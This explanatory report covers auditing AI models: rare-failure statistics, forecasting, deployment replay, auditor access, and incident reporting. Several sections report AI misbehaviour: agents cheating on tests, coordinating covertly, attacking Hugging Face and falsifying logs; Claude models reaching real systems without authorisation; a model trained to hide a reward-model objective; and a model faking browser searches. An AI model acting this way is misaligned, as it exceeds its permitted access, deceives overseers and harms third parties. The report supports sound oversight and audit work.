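Testing alone is impractical for extremely rare failures. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion would take about three billion runs without a failure. For ordinary software, it proposes proving mathematically that most inputs are safe and testing a sample of only the rest. Auditors cannot do the same for a large generative model because current interpretability methods explain too little of it.

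### When the judge makes mistakes

The arithmetic so far assumes that someone recognises every failure. When failures are rare, even a fairly accurate judge raises mostly false alarms. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1 per cent, and the judge catches 90 per cent of bad replies but wrongly flags 1 per cent of good ones. In a million replies, the numbers would be:

| | Replies | Flagged by the judge |
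|---|---|---|
| Bad | 1,000 | 900 |
| Good | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,890 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 alarms, or about 8 per cent, are correct. An auditor who treated the share of flagged replies as the failure rate would report 1.09 per cent, about eleven times the true rate.

The auditor could have a pharmacist check every flagged reply, which is far less work than checking a million but would not find the 100 failures that the judge missed. Correcting the rate by calculation takes less work, but the result is sensitive to small errors in the measured false-alarm rate. The auditor subtracts the false-alarm rate from the flagged share, then divides the result by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. Here that gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01), which is the correct 0.1 per cent. An auditor who had measured the false-alarm rate as 1.05 per cent instead of 1 per cent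 would get 0.04 per cent.

### Whether the tests resemble real use

The rule of three gives a bound only for the kind of input the auditor tested. Suppose all 3,000 test questions give the child's age, but 2 per cent of real questions say only "my little one" and the chatbot always answers these badly. The real failure rate is then at least 2 per cent, twenty times the rule's upper bound of 0.1 per cent, and more tests of the same kind would never reveal it.

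Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar test set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. By two measures of textual similarity, the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. The difference is partly deliberate, since the test sets imitate attackers rather than ordinary users. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

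Repeating one question many times gives good evidence about that question and much less about others. Suppose the auditor runs 3,000 tests by asking 30 questions 100 times each. If the outcome depends entirely on the question, the auditor has in effect run 30 tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent.

The outcome of a test usually depends only partly on the question. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of replies per question and ρ is the correlation between them (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always agree). With 25 replies per question and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 tests provide about as much information as 880 independent ones. Kaur applies the same correction to prompts that test designers write from a shared template.

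Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much the chance of a harmful reply depends on the wording of a request. They had a model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the tested models. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful reply to the original wording, but a 19 per cent chance with the worst of the 25 rewordings.

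Angell and colleagues also sent 313 harmful requests to five models, once at temperature zero and then 10,000 times with random sampling. The share of requests that produced at least one harmful reply rose from 1.6 to 74.0 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent for Olmo-3-7B. But a model judged the replies, and even rare judging mistakes add up over 10,000 replies per request. A judge that wrongly flagged one reply in 50,000 would produce about 18 per cent for Olmo even if Olmo had never given a harmful reply.

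### Estimating rare failures with fewer tests

Testers can run fewer tests if they make failures more common and then correct for the change. Angell and colleagues collect replies from an unsafe version of a model, which they create by adjusting its activations. They weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one, so a reply that the original would give a thousand times less often counts for a thousandth. The average over all replies, with harmless ones counting as zero, estimates the original model's failure rate. This method, called importance sampling, matched ordinary testing with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. Five hundred were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. But the method requires the model's weights, which most outsiders do not have.

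*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) describes a method for estimating how likely a rare failure is with only black-box access to the model. The method works for failures that come in degrees, such as extremely long replies that waste computing power. It splits the rare event into steps that are each common enough to measure. For example, if one reply in ten is unusually long, one in ten of those is longer still, and one in ten of those reaches the length that worries the auditor, the probability of reaching that length is one in 1,000. To measure each later step, the method varies the prompts that produced the longest replies so far.

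Eshra and colleagues obtained estimates with as few as 200 tests. However, a mathematical procedure generates the prompts, and they warn against reading the results as failure rates in real use.

### Forecasting the worst query

A developer may test 1,000 queries and then receive millions, some of them riskier than any in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to forecast how risky the worst of those queries will be. The method gives each query an elicitation probability, the chance that one reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that has produced only refusals in testing may still have an elicitation probability of 0.1 per cent.

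The method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability q into a score, −log(−log q), which rises with q. They take the ten highest scores in the test and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. The theory suggests these points should often lie close to a straight line. The researchers extend this line to estimate the scores of rarer queries.

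Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.1 per cent, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 1 per cent. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −6.9 and −4.6, so a tenfold increase in queries moves the logarithm a third of the way to zero. If this trend continues, each further tenfold increase moves it a third of the remaining way, giving −3.1 and then −2.0. The forecast is about 4.6 per cent for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 13 per cent for the riskiest in 100,000.

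Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Their forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all combinations of models and sample sizes, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error because it gives developers false confidence.

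Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a developer can calculate directly from the model's token probabilities. Someone who sees only the replies would have to send each query many times to estimate it. The forecast also assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and that attackers do not adapt to the model's replies. The researchers never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and forecasts for a widely used chatbot could require more.

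In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) got worse results with real user messages marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that any message would make a model begin its reply with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They suggest that the forecast line may bend beyond the tested range, or that the test may lack a rare kind of query that is riskier than any in it.

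To fix this, they train the model so that its highest scores follow the line more closely. In a small model, this reduced the squared forecast error on the toxic messages by a factor of 3.2. They caution that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, so developers should also check it with measurements not used in training.

### Replaying real conversations before release

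Developers can make their tests more representative by using real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A model judge then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers ran the same judge on real traffic to check their predictions. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 releases. The sample left out business and API customers and anyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data.

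Replayed conversations are also harder to recognise as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9 per cent of transcripts from traditional evaluations, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones.

In 13 cases, some kind of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common. The method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in seven.

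Predicting the rates themselves was harder. For GPT-5.4, replaying conversations did no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The worst miss was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. They blame most of their largest errors on differences between the replay software and the live product, which OpenAI may be able to fix. Because the same judge marked both sets of replies, a consistent bias in the judge would not show up as a forecasting error.

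Outsiders don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can replay public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried this in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, using about 100,000 conversations that volunteers contributed to the WildChat dataset in 2023 and 2024. Their predicted failure rates were off by a factor of about three on average. The errors were far larger for the kinds of failure most connected with agents, probably because WildChat is mostly short chats.

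Even a perfectly realistic replay can miss a failure that is rare enough. An auditor who replays 100,000 conversations has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one instance of a failure that occurs in 0.003 per cent of conversations. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying risky conversations more often and correcting for this afterwards. That would still miss a danger that arises only when a new model has abilities or tools that past conversations did not use.

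## What access outside reviewers get and what it changes

OpenAI's researchers could replay 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations because the company keeps the logs. Outside reviewers get only the access a company agrees to give them, which can range from an ordinary API account to working in the company's office. The terms of that access determine which questions reviewers can answer and sometimes how much of their findings they may publish.

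### From the chat window to the company's files

Black-box access is enough to measure a failure rate or to show that a model can do something, but it is much less useful for showing that a model can't. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, had this problem when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 through the API before release. It chose 38 of its hardest software tasks to look for an upper limit to the model's abilities, but didn't find one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had evaluated had failed. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgement partly on trends in earlier models and a little extra information from Anthropic.

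A company may also let reviewers see some of the model's internal signals, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot has begun a reply about a baby's medicine, and the probability that the next token is a dangerous number is 0.01 per cent. A reviewer who can see the probabilities learns this from one run, while a reviewer who sees only the replies would need about 30,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the number at least once. However, this probability applies to only one continuation of one text, and the chatbot could recommend a dangerous dose in many other ways. Reviewers may also see the written reasoning that a product hides from its customers. This can reveal whether the model identified the conversation as a possible test, although a model may do so without writing it down.

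White-box access lets reviewers experiment on the model itself. They can calculate which changes to an input would most increase the probability of a forbidden reply, and so find inputs that produce one much faster than by guessing. They can also fine-tune a copy to see whether an ability that seems to be missing returns after a little training. If it does, the developer had taught the model to decline without removing the ability. But the weights don't record what the chatbot told any particular customer.

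To answer most questions about a company's conduct, reviewers need documents, logs and conversations with staff. For example, they need these to find out whether the training data included the test questions, or who read the first complaints about children's doses and what they did next. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave the reviewers redacted and unredacted drafts of its report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model acting on its own would contribute to a later catastrophe. The company also answered written questions and let them interview employees.

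A reviewer can have one of these kinds of access without the others. The outsiders who investigated an OpenAI security incident in the summer of 2026 read more than a thousand internal transcripts, but they could not send any questions to the model that was mainly responsible.

### The dispute over black-box access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, made the first full case that outside reviewers need access to more than a model's inputs and outputs. They argue, in part, that reviewers with black-box access have to infer general patterns from the replies they happen to collect, while the model may fail on inputs that nobody would think to try.

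They also argue that black-box reviewers cannot test the parts of a system separately. If the pharmacy chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the customer sees much the same message whether the model declined it or a filter blocked it. The difference matters to every other business that uses the same model without that filter. It also matters for repairs, because a failure seen only from outside could have many causes.

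Casper and colleagues want auditors to have white-box access and information from outside the model, such as documentation, details of the training data and the developer's own test results. Developers worry that auditors might leak the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work on the company's premises or send their calculations to a server that returns the results without releasing the weights.

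*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box testing should be the minimum for any informative audit because it provides concrete evidence about the system itself, rather than someone's account of it in documents. The same test works on products with quite different internals, and an auditor can try situations that no customer has met yet. Black-box access also avoids some of the risks of letting outsiders handle the model.

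The two papers are largely compatible, since something can be necessary without being enough. But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* goes too far when it says black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how a system behaves in practice. Encarnación and colleagues found differences between ChatGPT's app and the API, so accurate results for one may not hold for the other.

### Four teams and a planted objective

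*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) provides experimental evidence on how access affects outside review. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden aim and then asked teams of researchers to find it.

The aim concerned reward models, programs that score a model's replies during training. Reward models make systematic mistakes, and a model can earn a high score by exploiting them. Marks and colleagues wrote fictional documents about such mistakes, including a supposed tendency to score recipes higher if they contained chocolate. They trained the model on the documents and then rewarded it for exploiting many of the mistakes. The finished model added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong. It also exploited mistakes it had only read about, which suggests it had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models and not just a collection of habits. Further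 training taught it to conceal this aim when asked.

Four teams then had about three days to investigate. They knew that the model had a hidden objective but not what it was. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to elicit the objective from the model. The fourth team had only API access and did not find it.

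This is suggestive evidence for Casper and colleagues' view, but only one team worked without the weights and data, so its failure could be due to bad luck or differences between the teams. The experiment also doesn't show how much the weights and the data each helped, because every successful team had both. Searching the data was probably easier than in a real audit, because the planted documents described the mistakes openly, and there might be no such documents for an objective that arose by accident.

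The teams also had the advantage of knowing there was something to find. An auditor of a commercial model doesn't know this. If the auditor finds nothing in three days, the model may be sound, or the auditor may have stopped too soon.

### Levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know which of these kinds of access the auditor had. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Audits at lower levels rely more on what the company tells the auditor.

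| Level | How the auditor works | What the findings can support | Proposed use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Conclusions mainly about a particular system | Starting point for frontier AI in general |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements | Conclusions about risks across the company | Near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art |
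| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Greater confidence than AAL-2, but still not enough to rule out deception | Early pilots, because full audits are not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Also has the means to detect a company that sets out to mislead | Confidence that no materially significant deception has taken place | Later pilots, because full audits are not yet feasible |

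Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice as of January 2026. Part of the step to AAL-2 is examining the company as well as the model. An AAL-1 auditor might confirm that a model refuses requests for help with a cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor would also ask how the company uses its models internally, who can access the weights and who has the authority to stop a release. Brundage and colleagues think auditors who test one component in isolation can easily draw the wrong conclusion about the whole company. They also point out that a model can do harm even if the company never releases it.

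The gap between AAL-2 and AAL-4 is wide because a dishonest company controls almost everything the auditor sees. It could supply a safer copy of the model for testing or leave logs out of the archive. To rule this out, an auditor would need to verify independently which models the company runs on its computers. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and developers to fund research on ways to do this.

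The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, argued in 2025 that an assessment should be tailored to the case. The argument has some merit. A reviewer who wants to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon needs biologists and a version of the model without its filters. One who wants to know whether a thief could copy the weights needs security engineers and may not need to use the model at all. But if every company negotiates its own terms, readers will struggle to compare reviews. Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees the contracts between developers and reviewers, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of reviews that use confidential information.

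An auditor could combine the two positions by choosing methods to suit the case and stating, on a common scale, how much the conclusions depend on the company's unverified statements.

Deeper access also creates a security problem, because each additional person with access to a model's weights or training methods could leak them. In 2026, the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank, proposed ways to make access secure. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing arrangements from other industries, such as showing the most sensitive material to only some of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share directly, though the auditor would then have to trust the summary.

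### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In early 2026, METR ran a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside frontier companies might act without permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies. A review of a single company could not have shown how widespread the misbehaviour was.

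METR then reviewed parts of Anthropic's second Risk Report, published in August and covering February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside reader's blog post about the 186-page document, points out that Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low" but was less confident in it because its models had become too capable for the best tests to measure. The company also disclosed that a gap in one of its safety classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

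Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the misalignment rating on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic gave them its internal version of the report, and they based their review on that document alone. They call the review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm was low.

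They reached this conclusion largely because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or on its success in training the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The overall rating stayed low because it depended mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities. That part of the argument is also the most likely to stop holding, since a more capable model would remove the main reason for the low rating. METR had already failed to find an upper limit for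 Mythos 5 by testing alone.

Reviewers who work only from a company's report can examine its reasoning and notice what is missing, but they can't search the company's records for evidence the report doesn't mention. Five days before METR published the review, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand a frontier company's systems as well as the company does.

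Access alone does not make a review good, because reviewers with thousands of documents still have to know where to look. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, also considers the evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests important, according to EconoTimes.

Preparing material for outsiders can itself expose problems. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. Anthropic found the incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff came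 across them in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The other major review of 2026 followed a more serious failure. In July, OpenAI was testing several models on a set of cybersecurity tasks called ExploitGym, using tens of thousands of agents that it intended to keep isolated from one another. Many of the tasks could not be completed in the permitted way, and agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Some found a way to communicate. About 1,200 agents eventually shared an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They seem mainly to have been looking for information about how OpenAI's software scored the tests.

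OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible for the attack, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model behind the attack as an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release. No customer or outside tester could have discovered its behaviour through a product or an API. This supports Brundage and colleagues' view that an audit should cover what companies do with models before release, as well as the models they sell.

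OpenAI published its 37-page report on 26 August. A 91-page analysis by outside researchers Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, appeared the same day (Fortune, 2026). The researchers took no payment from OpenAI. Platformer describes OpenAI's decision to give them access as voluntary and says nothing required the company to publish so much detail. Whether OpenAI had to report the incident to an authority is a separate question.

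#### What the investigators could ask

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) set out the terms of their work in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI defined the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data the investigators reviewed came from 7 July or later. The agreement listed seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

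The agreement excluded everything else, including any assessment of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation and its plans to prevent another incident. The investigators also did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

The dates mattered because there had been earlier warning signs. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems and were leaving one another messages there. The tests that led to the attack started less than two weeks later. Anyone investigating the company would ask who knew about these events and why OpenAI had still not isolated its agents properly. The agreed questions were about the agents, so the report describes in detail what they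 did but covers very little of what OpenAI's staff missed. It also does not cover the end of the episode, because the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July.

#### How more data changed the findings

The original plan allowed two days on OpenAI's premises. The investigators found gaps in their data, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. During the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a sample was bound to contain many attackers, so it could not show how many agents had seen the message board but did not join the attack.

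On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that it had found with a simple search for agents in contact with the board. This set overlapped with the earlier one, and together they contained about 1,300 transcripts. With the fuller set, the investigators could follow agents from the moment they encountered the board. They found that more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack had quickly joined in.

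They also checked how complete the new data was by taking a random sample of 100 messages from the board and searching their transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that agents in the dataset were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity. The transcripts themselves recorded a little over 90 per cent of it, because parts of many were missing.

Wijk and colleagues write that each return visit substantially deepened their understanding and led them to expand and revise the report. This is probably the clearest evidence of what access changes, because the investigators, the incident and most of the questions stayed the same while the data improved. If OpenAI had allowed only the original two days, the public would have received a less detailed account and might not have been able to tell.

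#### What the investigators had to take on trust

The investigators could not query the research model at the centre of the incident, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could no longer use it either. They therefore could not rerun the agents on solvable tasks to see whether the agents still cheated. Their answer to OpenAI's question about the test was that the impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. This is plausible and fits the transcripts, but it is an interpretation of records that they could not test by experiment.

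They also could not search OpenAI's systems and had to request each dataset. They noticed no sign of redaction in the transcripts, but had to rely on the company's statement that there was none. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, whom they describe as forthcoming.

Even the records the investigators received were not entirely reliable, because the agents had experimented with falsifying them. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified entries. All the falsifications the investigators found were obvious small tests, but they could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

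The greatest difficulty was the amount of material. The message board alone had about 1.2 million entries, and a single transcript could run to millions of tokens. Three people could not read this in six days, so they had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in API credits that OpenAI provided. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could but often had to defer to the agents' conclusions.

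These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues found that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They worried that it had chosen examples that made the attackers' reasoning look too charitable or their coordination too impressive. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have. They think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its errors.

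A different company's model would have reduced the risk of shared sympathies, but a thousand pages of analysis would still have been hard to check by hand. The investigators had firmer evidence for some findings because they could trace messages to the agents that wrote them. Their account of why the agents acted that way depends more on excerpts an AI selected, so it warrants more caution.

### What reviewers can publish

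An outside reviewer may see the decisive evidence but be unable to share it. The companies kept some control over publication in the OpenAI investigation and in both of METR's autumn reviews of Anthropic's Risk Report. Anthropic also kept some control over the publication of METR's separate study of how much AI was speeding up research at the company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared in November.

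| Work | Evidence the reviewers had | The company's powers | Effect on the published version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wijk and colleagues on OpenAI, August | Transcripts, message board records and staff | Could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Nothing important removed beyond what the report mentions |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic, October | Internal version of one report | Could redact any part or veto publication | No redactions, minor changes of wording and method |
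| METR on research at Anthropic, November | Extensive non-public data | Could redact any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative removed |

Anthropic had the strongest formal power over the October review but removed nothing from it. It removed a great deal from the November assessment, for which METR had seen far more. There are few cases, but the pattern makes sense because a reviewer with deeper access will base more of its conclusions on material that a company wants to keep confidential. Readers may therefore get a better-informed verdict but less of the evidence for it.

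Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It had also secured the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. The assessment includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, which is better than a report that omits the same evidence without saying so.

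They still cannot judge the evidence for themselves. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but thought the company might plausibly have crossed its own early warning threshold by then. An outside expert who suspected that METR was too lenient or too severe would have little evidence for checking that suspicion.

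Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, objects to this kind of arrangement in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that it is premature to talk of auditors "verifying" safety claims, because companies do not yet make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI and researchers have no settled methods for measuring that risk. A financial auditor can give a short opinion because accountants agree on what correct books look like. Without comparable standards for AI, an auditor's opinion is largely personal judgement, and the field cannot develop standards if the evidence behind each judgement stays secret.

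Anthropic replies, in its announcement about evaluators, that some safety information would be useful to malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It sees outside reviewers as a way to be publicly accountable without publishing everything. The commercial argument is weaker, because a company can describe almost any detail of its research as valuable to competitors. But if the evidence really would help rivals build more powerful systems sooner, publishing it could increase the danger that the review was supposed to assess.

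Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise: the public gets a summary or redacted version, while the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators get the full report. But outside researchers could not use the evidence to develop the better methods that Cotra thinks the field needs. The confidential summaries that SB 53 requires have the same limitation.

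## Recording and reporting harm after release

Most bad replies occur in an ordinary conversation with one customer, and investigators who review transcripts in bulk never see them. Outsiders learn about such a reply only if the customer notices the problem and tells someone, and that person keeps a record others can use.

### From a bad reply to a record

The mother who was told the wrong paracetamol dose for her baby noticed the mistake because she read the packet. Another parent might have given the dose and blamed any resulting symptoms on the baby's illness. People are least likely to notice errors that only an expert would recognise, so those errors are the least likely to be recorded.

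The mother then has to decide whom to tell. She could press a feedback button in the chat window, complain to the pharmacy chain, write to a regulator or contact a journalist. These reports end up in different files, and the company that trained the model may see none of them. The most useful report would include her exact question, the full reply, the time and the earlier conversation. A screenshot of the reply leaves out most of this, and she cannot supply the system prompt because she never saw it.

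To check the report, the chain can look up the conversation in its logs, but an outsider can only ask the question again. A good answer the second time is weak evidence against the report, because a rare bad reply may not recur even in 1,000 attempts.

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Audrey Eichenberger and colleagues, describes a 60-year-old man in the United States who developed bromide poisoning after replacing table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He said he had consulted ChatGPT, but his doctors did not have the conversation log and could not establish what it had told him. When they asked ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning. This makes the man's account more credible, but he may have asked a different question or ignored a caution.

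Whoever keeps the record then classifies it by type of harm, severity and likely cause, and links it to similar records. Ten complaints about children's doses in one week are more informative together than in ten separate inboxes. The chain can then correct the system prompt, add the mother's question to its regular tests and contact other parents who received similar replies. It should also record the date of the repair. Without that date, a later auditor could not tell whether the repair reduced complaints.

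### Incidents, near misses and flaws

In 2024, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Including indirect harm matters for chatbots, which usually cause harm through something a person does after reading a reply.

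A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a wrong dose that a mother caught in time. The OECD counts near misses as AI hazards, a wider category of events that could plausibly lead to an incident. Near misses are worth recording because they are more common than injuries and often have the same causes.

A flaw report describes a weakness in a system, even if the weakness has never harmed anyone or come close to doing so. Suppose a researcher finds that the pharmacy chatbot recommends a dose for a baby whenever the parent claims to be a nurse. The researcher could send the chain the prompts, the replies and the steps for reproducing them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for such reports and a way to send them to every company affected, since products built on the same model may have the same flaw. A flaw report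 is usually easier to check than an incident record because its author can repeat the test before sending it, but it doesn't show whether any customer has run into the problem.

### Two public collections

Anyone can submit a published account of an event, usually a news article, to the AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020. Editors decide whether the account describes an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system was implicated, and they group accounts of the same event under one incident number. Because the harm need only be alleged, the database can include disputed cases, and an entry is not a finding that the system caused the harm.

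The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, launched in 2023, is mostly automated. It scans many news articles, uses AI models to select and classify those that seem to describe an incident or hazard, and groups articles that seem to be about the same event. It works faster and covers more news than a team of editors, but it can misread an article, split one event into two, or count a general warning about AI as a hazard.

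The two collections therefore produce very different totals. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* counted 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD's monitor can record several hundred incidents and hazards in a busy month. The monitor also counts hazards and uses a different method for deciding what is one event, so the gap between the totals does not show how many incidents the database missed.

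Both collections rely heavily on press reports, so they reflect what journalists choose to cover. A journalist is more likely to write about a famous chatbot than an obscure one, and about a death than a hundred mildly wrong answers. The collections can easily miss events in countries where the press rarely covers technology, and harms that victims prefer to keep private. They are still useful for learning what kinds of harm have occurred. An auditor of the pharmacy chatbot could search them for medical cases and turn each into a test question, even if the collections are incomplete.

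### What companies must report

Companies hold the logs and receive the complaints, so lawmakers in the EU and several US states require some companies to report serious cases to the authorities. The rules differ on who must report, which cases they must report and how soon.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads directly or indirectly to any of four results:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health
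- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices, must report these incidents to national authorities. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main high-risk requirements for uses such as recruitment until as late as December 2027.

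Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is in this category. Companies that have signed the Code of Practice must meet specific deadlines for these reports. They must also send updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

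California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident". The text of the law, which CounselStack reproduces, lists four kinds:

- access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights, without authorisation, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
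- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

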